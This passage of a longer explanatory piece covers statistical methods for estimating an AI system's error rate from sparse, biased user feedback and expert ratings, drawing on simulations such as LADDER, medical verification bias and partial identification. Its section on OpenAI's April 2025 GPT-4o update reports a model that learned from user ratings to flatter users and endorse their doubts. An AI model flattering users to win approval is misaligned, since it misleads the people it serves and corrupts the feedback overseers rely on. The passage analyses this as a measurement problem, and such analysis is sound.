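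The 73.1% is higher than the system's 60% rate of agreement with the most probable answers, because some of those answers are probably wrong. It is also higher than 46.6%, the average probability of the system's answers based on the experts' ratings. Lehner explains that this average is always too low because it leaves out the evidence that the system's answer itself provides about the truth.

The ten cases illustrate the arithmetic but are too few to estimate anything. In four of the five groups, the formula gives an impossible accuracy: 103%, −21%, 214% and 275%. The 73.1% average comes from replacing these values with 0% or 100%. Without that replacement, it would be 127%.

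### What happens when the experts differ

Lehner assumes that each case has one correct answer, that the experts rate it independently, and that more accurate experts can be expected to agree more. Lehner proves that the third assumption is guaranteed to hold only if all experts are equally accurate, all cases are equally hard, and all wrong answers are equally likely to be chosen.

Differences in difficulty show why. Suppose there are five categories and experts are right on 90% of the easy half of the cases and 30% of the hard half, or 60% overall. Two such experts agree on about 81% of the easy cases and 21% of the hard ones, or 51% overall. If their accuracy were 60% on every case, they would agree on only 40%. The formula in the first step converts 51% agreement to an accuracy of 70%, which is 10 points too high.

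Lehner first simulated experts who met every condition. Three experts, each right 60% of the time, sorted 5,000 cases into five categories, and the system's true accuracy ranged from 10% to 90%. The estimates clustered tightly around the true accuracy throughout that range, although the experts' kappa with each other averaged only 0.25. With 200 cases, the estimates stayed within about 10 percentage points of the true accuracy. With 50 cases and experts who were right 40% of the time, the estimates were nearly unrelated to it.

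A margin of ten points is wide for a good system. If the true accuracy is 90%, estimates within that margin range from 80% to 100%, which means error rates from 20% down to 0%.

Lehner then violated all the conditions at once. The simulated experts had accuracies of 50%, 60% and 70%. A third of the cases were easier by 20 points and a third harder, for both the experts and the system, and some mistakes were much more likely than others. The estimates still rose with the system's true accuracy, but they were too high for poor systems and too low for good ones. The experts agreed more often than equally accurate experts would if all cases were equally hard, so the method overestimated their accuracy (64% instead of 60%) and attributed too many of the disagreements to errors by the system.

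Lehner also reports what each violation does on its own when the system is right 90% of the time and the experts average 60%:

| What varies | Estimated error rate (true rate 10%) |
|---|---|
| Experts' accuracy: 40%, 60% and 80% | 7.6% |
| Difficulty of the cases, by the same amount | 14.3% |
| How likely each particular mistake is, at random | 13.6% |
| Near misses twice as likely as the next nearest mistake | 16.8% |

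The bias grows as the experts get worse. With all the violations combined and experts who averaged 40% accuracy, a system with a true accuracy of 90% was estimated to be around 60% accurate, so its estimated error rate was about four times the true one.

Lehner calls such estimates conservative because they make a good system look worse than it is. But whether they are conservative depends on who makes the same mistakes as whom. In these simulations, no expert saw the system's answer. When an expert copies the system, as in the earlier spam example, the estimates make the system look better than it is.

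For three experts and five categories, Lehner recommends at least 200 cases if kappa is around 0.3 and 100 if it is around 0.55. Either sample size should put the estimate within 10 points of the truth about 90% of the time. If kappa is below 0.2, the evaluator should check whether some disagreements are much more common than others, which would suggest bias. The method doesn't suit forecasts, because a forecaster's opinion is not an observation of the outcome.

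A later paper, *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, takes up the same question but gives limits instead of an estimate. It gives an upper limit on the experts' average accuracy and proves that the system is right at least as often as it matches the experts' combined verdict. If the experts average at most 89.4% and the system matches their majority on 92% of cases, the system must be better than the average expert.

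The proof assumes that where the majority is wrong, the system is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. For yes/no questions, this means the system must correctly answer most of the questions the majority gets wrong. A system trained on labels from similar people may instead have learned to repeat their mistakes. The paper tested its bounds on artificial tasks where a rule fixes the right answer, then applied them to tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text. It concluded that several models were very probably more accurate than the average annotator on the latter tasks, but those tasks had no known right answers to confirm this.

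### One sparse verdict per answer

LADDER, the simulation by Yin and colleagues mentioned at the start, resembles a chatbot's feedback log more than a panel of experts does. In it, 18 AI models each answered multiple-choice questions in 50 sessions of 50. The simulated user was reliable in three of the 20 subjects and mostly noncommittal in the rest. Fixed rules then classified each of the user's replies as an approval, a correction or neither.

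The task was to work out from these records how accurate the model had been in each subject. The score is called Capability Boundary Fidelity (CBF):

CBF = 1 − average over subjects of |estimated accuracy − true accuracy|

If a model's true accuracy is 90% in biology and 60% in law, and the estimate is 80% for both, the errors are 10 and 20 points. They average 15 points, so the score is 0.85.

Yin and colleagues compared five ways of using the same verdicts. The simplest takes the share of approvals across all subjects and uses it for every subject. The second calculates a separate share for each subject, and the third, called Beta, does the same after adding one imaginary approval and one imaginary correction to each subject. The other two, adapted from Dawid–Skene and GLAD, also estimate how reliable the users are.

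Within single sessions, the overall average scored best for 14 of the 18 models. For GPT-5.5 it scored 0.80, while the other four scored between 0.60 and 0.61.

This result mostly reflects how the methods handle subjects with no verdicts. The rules found a verdict on only 5% to 16% of answers, depending on the model, so a session of 50 questions yielded between two and eight verdicts across 20 subjects. For a subject with none, the four subject-by-subject methods fell back on 50%, which is 43 points too low for a model that is right 93% of the time. The overall average is a more sensible estimate for those subjects. It lost on the three least accurate models, where 50% is a reasonable guess, and on Qwen-Max, whose feedback was badly skewed.

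When Yin and colleagues pooled all 50 sessions, most subjects had some feedback and the advantage shrank. The overall average then did best for eight models, the GLAD-style method for six and Beta for four. But the verdicts still provided little information about differences between subjects. For three of the five models examined more closely, Beta's estimates of those differences were less accurate than assuming there were none.

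For comparison, Yin and colleagues also asked each model to guess its own accuracy in each subject without any feedback. These guesses scored 0.75 on average, about the same as the overall average for feedback in single sessions. The scores varied widely between models. GLM-5 scored 0.90, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro underestimated its accuracy by 68 points and scored 0.32.

The overall average is the nearest thing in LADDER to the recorded error rate r. Its published bias, measured on the pooled records, gives approximately these figures:

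| Model | True error rate | Error rate according to the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 58% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39% | 29% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 25% | 24% |
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7% | 16% |

As in the example of the thousand answers, the record makes weak models look better than they are and strong models look worse. A few mistaken verdicts are enough to make a strong model look worse. The simulated users gave 391 usable verdicts on GPT-5.5's answers, and only 27 were mistaken, all outside the users' own subjects. Nearly all of the 27 were corrections of right answers, and they raised the apparent error rate among the answers with verdicts from 6% to 13%.

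### Which answers get a verdict

The earlier comparison of mistaken and missing verdicts used these pooled records. Simple counting by subject scored 0.852 on average, 0.886 with the mistaken verdicts corrected, and 1 with a correct verdict on every answer. The last score is 1 by definition, since counting complete and correct verdicts reproduces the truth.

For four of the models, correcting the users' mistaken verdicts made the estimates worse. Qwen-Turbo's answers that received verdicts, for example, were 7.4 points more accurate than its answers as a whole, so verdicts with no mistakes would have overstated its accuracy. The mistaken verdicts lowered the estimate to within half a point of the true figure.

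Missing verdicts increase error because they leave less data and because they are not missing at random. A further experiment helps separate these two effects. Counting was off by 9.5 points per subject when a random 12.5% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers had correct verdicts, and by 17.8 points when the correct verdicts were on the 12.1% of answers that had actually drawn feedback. Nearly half of the 17.8-point error therefore came from which answers had verdicts rather than how few did.

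In the most extreme case, Qwen-Max was right on 78.8% of all its answers but on only 50% of those with a verdict (79 of 158), so correcting the mistaken verdicts could not make the estimate accurate. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* notes that when the chance of getting feedback depends on whether the answer was right, as it did here, there are two equations for three unknowns.

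The rules missed most of the simulated users' praise but caught most of their criticism, so the users were not the main cause. In the users' own subjects, the rules recorded an approval for only 58 of the 293 right answers from Qwen-Max. Another 59 of the replies included the words "that was accurate", which the rules did not recognise. The rules recorded a correction for 60 of the 78 wrong answers.

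Yin and colleagues then wrote better rules, which match phrases such as "well done" and "spot on". They had a language model classify 358 replies and checked both sets of rules against its labels. The original rules had picked up 22% of users' approvals and corrections, and the new ones picked up 73%. Coverage rose to between 18% and 36%. The overall average now led for 11 models instead of 14, and its score for Qwen-Max rose from 0.66 to 0.80.

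Much of the seemingly missing feedback in LADDER had therefore been given, but in words the software could not parse. Any operator who turns written comments into verdicts faces the same problem. The software is another fallible rater, and its error rates can differ between praise and complaints.

### Why single verdicts defeat Dawid–Skene

Dawid–Skene exists to deal with unreliable raters, yet it did no better than simple counting on most of these models. The reason is that each answer had at most one verdict, so each subject supplies only one equation, the one for r. Suppose users correct 16% of a model's chemistry answers and 34% of its law answers. All of these explanations fit exactly:

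| Catch rate s | False-correction rate f | Error rate in chemistry | Error rate in law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 16% | 34% |
| 70% | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| 76% | 16% | 0% | 30% |

Each additional subject would add one equation but also one unknown, so the analyst would always be two equations short. Separating the users who know a subject from those who don't wouldn't solve this either, because each group has its own s and f, which can change to fit a new set of error rates as long as every rate stays between 0% and 100%. Hui and Walter could solve a similar problem with two tests and two groups because they had both test results for each person and could see how often the results agreed.

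Yin and colleagues demonstrated the problem by giving the estimators a correct verdict on every answer from GPT-5.4. Beta scored 0.994. Dawid–Skene scored 0.765 after its usual 50 rounds, and 0.716 when run until the fit stopped improving. Dawid–Skene had no information showing that the verdicts were all correct, and it converged on another explanation that fitted them just as well.

With 30% of the verdicts on GPT-5.5 reversed at random, the GLAD-style method scored 0.91 and Beta scored 0.74. But this artificial noise matched the GLAD-style method's assumption that users are equally reliable on right and wrong answers. Stopping the fit early also helped, since a full fit scored 0.80. Starting from the assumption that one group of users is wrong more often than right reduced the score to 0.30.

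*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) describes how the standard Dawid–Skene procedure behaves when each case has only one label. The procedure starts from the majority vote, which in this case is just that label. Every rater therefore matches the majority, and the procedure estimates that every rater is perfect.

They address this by training a classifier on all the labels and comparing each rater with its predictions. Suppose some raters are always right and others label at random. Random labels have no pattern to learn, so the classifier learns mostly from the good raters and agrees with them more often than with the others. This works if each rater has labelled enough cases and the classifier can learn the right answers. To use it on a chatbot's log, an operator would need a second model that can distinguish the chatbot's right answers from its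 wrong ones, and such a model may not exist for difficult questions.

### Several ratings or one

The two studies differ most in what a second opinion on the same case makes possible. Suppose an AI and an expert sort cases into five categories and agree on 55% of them. Under Lehner's assumptions, they would agree this often if the AI were right 90% of the time and the expert 60%, or the reverse. Adding more cases can't show which of them is more accurate.

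Having a second, equally good expert judge the same cases makes it possible to estimate how accurate the experts are. Two experts who are each right 60% of the time agree on 40% of cases, and two who are each right 90% of the time agree on 81%. With this agreement rate, Lehner can credit a system with being better than its judges.

The volume of data matters less. Lehner's 600 ratings, from three experts on each of 200 cases, estimate the system's accuracy to within about 10 points when the assumptions hold. In LADDER, GPT-5.5's pooled record contains 2,500 answers. Even when every answer had a verdict, reversing 30% of the verdicts at random left Beta's estimates 26 points too far from the truth. If the operator had known the 30% reversal rate, the Rogan–Gladen formula would have removed nearly all of that error.

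An operator who doesn't know the raters' error rates and can collect 600 ratings should therefore get three on each of 200 answers instead of one on each of 600. The three raters also have to work independently. This is rarely possible with a feedback log, since each conversation usually has only one user. For training a classifier, by contrast, Khetan and colleagues found that labelling many cases once is better than labelling fewer cases repeatedly, if the raters are good enough.

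### What simulated users cannot show

LADDER gave its simulated users the answer key. It instructed them to confirm right answers and correct wrong ones in their three subjects. In other subjects, they were to accept right answers and either accept wrong ones or express uncertainty. When the rules produced a verdict in the users' three subjects, it was correct between 92% and 100% of the time.

A simulated user with the answer key can't be fooled by a fluent wrong answer, share the AI's misconceptions about a familiar subject, or give up a correct belief because the AI sounds confident. LADDER therefore leaves out the influence of the AI's answer on the user's verdict. The catch rates and false-correction rates in its records come from the instructions, the simulating model and the rules used to interpret the replies, so they don't measure how real people behave.

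Yin and colleagues gave the Dawid–Skene and GLAD-style methods one advantage in the simulation, a list of the subjects each user knew, which few operators would have. Morris and colleagues warn about this confusion, but here the extra information makes the methods' poor results more convincing, because they fell short even with it.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how much simulated users differ from real ones. In the study, 451 people and 31 language models played customers in the same 165 airline and shop tasks, served by the same AI agent. The simulated customers were wordier, more polite and more cooperative. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people. Where people complained, the models tended to try another approach without complaining, which would leave fewer corrections in a log.

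Simulated customers also made the agent look better. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people, but up to 77.8% with the most accommodating models. GPT-5.1's overall ratings of the conversations were higher than people's by 18% of the scale, though it was slightly stricter about whether the task had succeeded. A log of simulated verdicts could therefore be biased in different directions on different questions.

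Real users also disagreed with the benchmark, which automatically compares the final state of the shop's or airline's database with the expected one. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successes. Some may have missed a real failure, while others may have found an acceptable solution that the check did not allow for. A simulated user that starts from the answer key cannot reproduce either behavior.

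Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate on the shop tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. Compared with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, simulated customers made the agent look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones, so a single correction factor would not fix the errors.

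Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini how real customers behave. Some of its habits became more like people's, but its overall similarity to them fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index. Separate groups of people score 92.7 when compared with one another. The researchers recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to check the conclusions.

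## Feedback from real users: who gives it and what it shows

Most users of an AI system never say whether an answer was good. Their silence may mean that the answer was right, that they didn't notice it was wrong, or that they noticed but didn't report it.

Suppose the AI in the running example gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong (a 5% error rate), and its users recognise every wrong answer. Satisfied users press the thumbs-up button 2% of the time, and dissatisfied users press the thumbs-down button 20% of the time, so the log holds 19 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down. An operator would estimate an error rate of 1% by counting silence as approval, or 34% by ignoring the silent users.

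### How selective response distorts a rating

Let q be the share of answers that are satisfactory. If every user judges correctly, q is the same as accuracy, 1 − e. Satisfied users respond with some probability a, and dissatisfied users are k times as likely to respond, so their probability is ka. Out of N answers, the log will hold about Nqa good ratings and N(1 − q)ka bad ones. The share of good ratings is therefore

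q / (q + k(1 − q))

Both N and a cancel out. If everyone became twice as willing to respond, the operator would have twice as many ratings with the same distortion. Only k matters:

| k | Recorded share of good ratings if 95% of answers are satisfactory | If 83% are satisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 98% |
| 1 | 95% | 83% |
| 3 | 86% | 62% |
| 9.5 | 67% | 34% |
| 30 | 39% | 14% |

An analyst who knows k can undo the distortion by converting the recorded share to odds and multiplying by k. A recorded share of 34% means odds of 34 to 66, or 0.52. If k is 9.5, the corrected odds are about 4.9, which is a true share of 83%. But the same recorded share gives a true share of 61% if k is 3, and 34% if k is 1.

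Even the direction of the distortion varies. Digitopoly's *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay* (2014) argues that eBay made it harder for buyers to complain than to praise, so unhappy buyers tended to say nothing (a k below 1). In its example, two sellers each have 99 positive ratings and one negative, but the first made 120 sales and the second 150. Both score 99% on ratings alone, although 20 of the first seller's customers and 50 of the second's left no rating. Positive ratings make up 82.5% of the first seller's sales and 66% of the second's. Some silent buyers were surely satisfied, so these lower figures aren't the true shares of satisfied buyers either, but the difference between them is a reason to trust the second seller less.

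In *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, Dellarocas and Wood developed a way to estimate trading risks despite this bias. Their method is for sites where the buyer and the seller can both rate a sale, but a chatbot's log has ratings only from the user.

Sometimes people respond mainly when they feel strongly. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2012) reports a survey of people who rate music online. About 65% said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. Most rated songs they loved more often than songs they felt neutral about, and somewhat more often than songs they hated.

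### The product that scored 34%

Operators of AI products usually expect most feedback to be complaints. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Andrea Morandi and Mahesh Viswanathan of Cisco cite a deployed AI product whose share of satisfactory answers was 34% according to user feedback and 83% after correction. Both figures come from an earlier disclosure, Gupta and Morandi (2025), *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization*. The 83% is an estimate, and the later paper leaves confirmation on a labelled product to future work.

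If only dissatisfaction made users more likely to respond, a gap this large would require a k of about 9.5. But the type of request could also contribute to the gap, since some types in the product were more than 28 times as likely to draw feedback as others. Suppose 9,000 out of 10,000 requests are simple look-ups, which the AI answers satisfactorily 90% of the time, and 1,000 are debugging problems, which it gets right 20% of the time. Users rate 1% of the look-ups and 28% of the debugging answers, whether or not they are satisfied. This produces 90 ratings for look-ups, 81 of them good, and 280 for debugging, 56 of them good. Only 37% of the ratings are therefore good, even though 83% of all the answers are satisfactory.

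Post-stratification corrects this kind of distortion. Pollsters use it when some groups answer surveys more readily than others. As in a stratified audit, the analyst sorts the answers into groups and weights each group by its size in the full log, but estimates the share of good answers in each group from users' ratings instead of reviewers' checks. In the example, this gives 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 20%, or 83%.

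Post-stratification works only if, within each group, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to respond. If dissatisfied users are instead five times as likely to respond in both groups, the share of good ratings falls to 64% for look-ups and 5% for debugging, and the post-stratified estimate is 58% instead of 83%. Finer groups help only if they separate good answers from bad ones, but even two people who ask the same question about a password may not both get a useful reply.

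### Three unknowns and two counts

Within a group, the operator knows how many answers drew a thumbs-up and how many drew a thumbs-down. The unknowns are the share of satisfactory answers and the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users. If 10,000 answers drew 200 thumbs-up and 300 thumbs-down, all of these explanations fit exactly:

| Satisfactory answers | Satisfied users who respond | Dissatisfied users who respond | k |
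|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 3.3% | 0.17 |
| 40% | 5% | 5% | 1 |
| 80% | 2.5% | 15% | 6 |
| 95% | 2.1% | 60% | 28.5 |

The share is therefore not identifiable without some outside knowledge of how people respond. Morandi and Viswanathan proposed supplying that knowledge as a prior, a range of values that a Bayesian model treats as plausible before it is fitted to the data. They set priors of around 7% for the response rate of satisfied users and around 2.5 for k, with wide margins, but no informative prior on answer quality.

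They tested the idea on UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored the answers of several AI models from 1 to 10. They took 20,000 answers and treated GPT-4's scores as the truth, counting 7 or more as satisfactory, which made the true share 62.5%. One program grouped the answers into 18 topics by the meaning of the prompts, and another simulated which answers drew feedback. The simulated users never misjudged an answer, so the test isolates the effect of who responds.

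In the main test, k varied between topics and could be as high as 10. Only 26% of the ratings were good, 36 points below the true share. Four Bayesian models without informative priors missed by 22 to 33 points, and the model with priors about response rates missed by 8. Results for other levels of bias were as follows, in percentage points of error:

| Highest possible k | Plain average of ratings | Post-stratification by topic | Model with priors on response rates |
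|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 13.0 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 26.1 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 32.8 | 12.9 |

The plain average was off by 2.5 to 43 points, though the paper's abstract incorrectly gives the lower figure as 25. When satisfied and dissatisfied users responded equally often, the plain average was more accurate than the informed model, because the model corrected for a bias that wasn't there.

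In 50 repeats of the main test, the informed model's 95% interval always contained the true share, though it was typically 40 percentage points wide. The post-stratified model's interval was typically 6 points wide and never contained the true share. Standard checks of fit would not have revealed this problem, because both models predicted the observed ratings about equally well. The disclosure behind the 83% figure uses this post-stratified model as its core method, which is another reason to treat the figure with caution.

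The informed model was also tested under easier conditions than most operators could provide, because its prior for satisfied users was centred on 7%, exactly the average response rate in the simulation. An operator would have to estimate this number. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest doing this from the product's dashboard by provisionally assuming that half of the answers are satisfactory, so that k is the number of thumbs-down divided by the number of thumbs-up.

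For the product that scored 34%, k is 66/34, or 1.9. The formula then gives a corrected share of 50%, which is the figure the operator assumed. Any other record would also produce 50%. Morandi and Viswanathan deny that the procedure is circular. They argue that the priors are wide enough to allow for any true share between 30% and 70%, a range they call wider than is reasonable for a commercial product, but their own product's estimated share of 83% is outside it. On UltraFeedback the true share was 62.5%, so a method that leans towards 50% could not produce a large error.

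An operator could instead measure k by asking a random sample of silent users for a verdict and persuading nearly all of them to reply. The random audit of answers described earlier would give the error rate without needing k.

The grouping program could not place 9,768 of the 20,000 answers in any topic, and the study dropped them. An operator who did the same would be estimating the quality of only about half the product's answers, and would probably leave out the most unusual requests.

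### When experts check only the suspicious cases

Medical researchers have studied a similar problem for decades. Doctors usually send a patient for a biopsy only after an abnormal screening test, so they seldom find out whether patients with normal results have the disease. Judging the test only on the verified patients distorts estimates of its accuracy, a problem called verification bias. Begg and Greenes published a correction for it in 1983.

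*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients. A scan is abnormal for 100 of them, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%, and correctly cleared 35 of 60 people without cancer, or 58%.

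The Begg–Greenes correction applies the disease rate found in verified patients to unverified patients with the same test result, as *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains. Two-thirds of the verified patients with abnormal scans had cancer, so about 67 of all 100 patients with abnormal scans should have it. One in eight of the verified patients with normal scans had cancer, so 50 of all 400 patients with normal scans should have it. The scan therefore caught 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%, and cleared 350 of 383 healthy people, or 91%. It was poor at finding cancer and good at recognising healthy people, the opposite of what the uncorrected figures had suggested.

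The same calculation applies if the 500 patients are an AI's answers, the abnormal scans are users' corrections, and the biopsies are expert reviews. If experts mostly review answers that users corrected, the users' catch rate s appears to be 91% instead of 57%, and their false-correction rate f appears to be 42% instead of 9%. The AI's error rate e appears to be 48%, the share of reviewed answers that were wrong, but the estimate adjusted for this uneven review is 23%.

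This correction assumes that, among cases with the same test result, whether a case is verified does not depend on its true status. The assumption fails when a doctor orders a biopsy because a patient with a normal scan looks ill, or when a reviewer chooses to check uncorrected answers that look odd.

The corrected catch rate also depends on very few cases. Each of the five cancers found in people with normal scans represents ten in the full group. If the biopsies had found only two, the corrected catch rate would be 77%, and if they had found none, it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected catch rate of 100% because it had no verified misses. One would have lowered the rate to 70%. They also simulated screening 5,000 people and verifying 10% of them, mostly those with high test results. The corrected measure of the test's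 accuracy was about as imprecise as one from a sample of 100 people who were all verified.

The error rate changes less. If there were two cancers among patients with normal scans, rather than five, the estimated share of patients with cancer would fall from 23% to 17%.

### What the ratings establish by themselves

Data are missing at random if, among cases with the same recorded characteristics, the missing outcomes have the same distribution as the observed ones. Post-stratification and the Begg–Greenes method both assume this. If dissatisfied users respond more often than other users with the same recorded characteristics, the data are missing not at random. Manski (2003) shows in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* that the observed data cannot refute the missing-at-random assumption, because testing it would require the missing outcomes.

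Manski's alternative is to begin with no assumption about the missing outcomes. If a share c of answers have a verdict, and a share p of those verdicts are good, the true share of satisfactory answers lies between

cp and cp + (1 − c)

The lower limit on the share of good answers counts every unrated answer as bad, and the upper limit counts every one as good. With 5% coverage and 34% good ratings, the true share is between 1.7% and 96.7%, so the error rate is between 3.3% and 98.3%. At this coverage, the range is 95 points wide however many users the product has. Even these limits assume that the users' ratings are correct. Choi and colleagues derive the same limits for AI answers that people have partly checked, and note that a small audit can give a narrower range because it samples answers at random.

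A range this wide is of little use for most decisions, but adding weak assumptions one at a time shows how much each one narrows it. If the operator is confident that dissatisfied users are at least as likely to respond as satisfied ones, and at most ten times as likely, the share of satisfactory answers is between 34% and 84%. If they are five to ten times as likely, the share is between 72% and 84%. Stronger assumptions narrow the range but make the conclusion less credible, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. Publishing the assumptions with the range at least lets readers dispute them.

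### What people write back to a chatbot

Users who never rate a response may still react to it in their next message, such as by writing "that's wrong" or asking the same question again. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for such reactions in two public collections of conversations. WildChat came from people who got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M came from a site people used mainly to test and compare models.

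The researchers labelled 109 conversations by hand, marking each user message after the first as praise, one of four kinds of negative feedback, or neither. The negative kinds were rephrasing the request, pointing out an error without correcting it, pointing out an error and correcting it, and asking for something that was missing. Later in conversations, more than half of the user messages contained feedback, which was mostly negative and rarely praise.

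This doesn't mean that more than half of the answers were wrong. An earlier study had chosen the LMSYS conversations because they contained feedback. Both samples also included only conversations with at least two user messages, so the labels leave out people who left after one answer, satisfied or not. And "Could you label the y-axis?" counts as negative feedback, even though the unlabeled chart may have been exactly what the user first asked for.

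Liu and colleagues found that requests whose answers drew praise were slightly more toxic than average. In some examples they read, users praised a model for complying with a request it should have refused and encouraged it to continue. The requests that led to praise were also the least clear and specific in the LMSYS data but the clearest and most specific in WildChat, perhaps because WildChat users were thanking the model for help with hard problems. Praise could therefore mean different things on the two sites. Refusals made up less than 3% of answers in every group, too few to account for the complaints.

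An operator with millions of conversations needs software to find the feedback, and that software makes mistakes. In LADDER, two of the researchers agreed fairly well on which messages contained feedback (kappa was 0.70). GPT-4o-mini, given the same task with examples, found only 36% of the feedback messages, and 39% of the messages it flagged were not feedback. At those rates, it would flag about 59 messages for every 100 that contained feedback. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and a current one would probably do better.

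Explicit votes contain mistakes too. In February 2026, MIT News reported on research into websites that rank AI models by people's votes. On one relatively robust site, which used expert voters, removing 83 influential votes out of 2,575 changed which model ranked first. Many influential votes appeared to be errors in which the voter chose the clearly worse answer, perhaps by misclicking.

### Whether the complaints help

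Liu and colleagues also tested whether feedback could improve a model. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, sometimes giving it the complaint and sometimes only the original request. A scoring model that was given the complaint rated the rewrite based on it higher only 48% of the time. They then trained two small models on the rewrites, using conversations from each of the two collections. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, models trained on the rewrites that used complaints did better in three of four comparisons. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, they did worse in all four. Liu and colleagues concluded that such feedback is a noisy signal for training.

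Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) later disputed this in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They argue that the feedback is useful and that AI judges fail to notice the improvement. They took 500 difficult requests with answers from OpenAI's o3 model and planted four kinds of error in them, giving 2,000 cases. One error, for example, removed the condition from a database command, so that it would delete every user account instead of only the inactive ones. A model then tried to improve each answer, with or without a simulated user's complaint explaining the fix. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was given the explanation, judged whether the error was gone.

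They repeated this with 1,000 real complaints from public chat logs. The shares of problems fixed were:

| Model improving the answer | Planted errors, no feedback | Planted errors, with feedback | Real complaints, no feedback | Real complaints, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 49% | 81% | 26% | 53% |

Less specific feedback, with roughly the information in a thumbs-down, also helped. In a smaller test with 400 planted errors per model, saying only that something was wrong raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 90% for Gemini and from 49% to 60% for Qwen.

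For the cases where only the version written with feedback had fixed the problem, the researchers then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which version was better, without showing it the complaint. For Gemini 3 Flash's answers, it chose the fixed version in 55% of cases with planted errors and 34% with real complaints. For Qwen's, the figures were 81% and 54%. In the remaining cases it chose the unfixed version or called a tie. The versions written without feedback contained more changes of style, which may have led Gemini 3.1 Pro to favor them.

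The results for planted errors are more convincing. When a person checked a sample of the verdicts on whether problems were fixed, agreement (kappa) was 0.81 for planted errors and 0.24 for real complaints. With real complaints, "fixed" also meant that the new answer did what the complaint asked, so a model that had read the complaint had an obvious advantage. A judge that hadn't read it could reasonably prefer a different answer.

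The title overstates the case, since Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86% of the planted errors without feedback. When the judge compared an original answer with its corrupted copy, it chose the original at least 96% of the time. It had trouble when the error was one of many differences between the two versions.

The study does offer evidence that users can be a partly independent check. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's answers, it picked the fixed version 88% of the time if the error could be repaired without feedback, but 72% of the time if the repair had needed feedback. AI judges are thus more likely to miss the errors that AI models have trouble fixing, and a user who knows what the command was supposed to delete can supply information that both lack.

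This evidence is less informative about how often real users are right. The simulated users complained only about real errors, so their false-correction rate was zero by design. Don-Yehiya and colleagues filtered the complaints in the real logs, keeping only those that a model judged relevant to anyone asking the same question. This removed just over half of them. Their example of a complaint to remove is a user asking for a pasta recipe and then saying that it should be vegan. A person checked 165 of the model's decisions and agreed with 86%. If the filter is roughly right, a chat log would contain about twice as many negative reactions as claims, true or not, that the answer was at fault.

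### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Approval can also rise while the answers get worse. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. By April 27, the company had concluded that something was wrong, and it began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward in training, so the model learned to give the kind of answers users rated highly. OpenAI still considers the ratings useful and says that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong". But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new reward, together with other changes, weakened the main reward, which had been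 limiting flattery. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

The checks before release relied partly on the same kind of evidence. OpenAI gave the update to a small share of users and compared their ratings and behaviour with those of other users. The users who had the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test that could confirm their impression. It released the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

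OpenAI didn't publish an error rate for either version or measure how much of the change came from the ratings, so the case can't show how far approval and accuracy diverged. The running example shows how they could diverge. Suppose an update makes an AI more flattering. Its error rate rises from 5% to 6%, but users doubt it less and catch 40% of its errors instead of 60%. If they still wrongly correct 4% of the right answers, the recorded error rate falls from 6.8% to 6.2%. A company that chose between the two versions by counting corrections would choose the less accurate one, and training a model to reduce corrections would reward further flattery.

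## Experiments that measure how well people catch AI errors

An experiment can show directly whether flattery, or anything else, makes users miss more errors. The researcher mixes AI answers containing planted errors with answers known to be right, then asks people to check them all. If a user corrects 60 of 100 planted errors, the catch rate s is about 60%. If the same user changes 40 of 1,000 right answers, the false-correction rate f is about 4%. The 95% margins of error are about ±10 percentage points for s and just over ±1 point for f.

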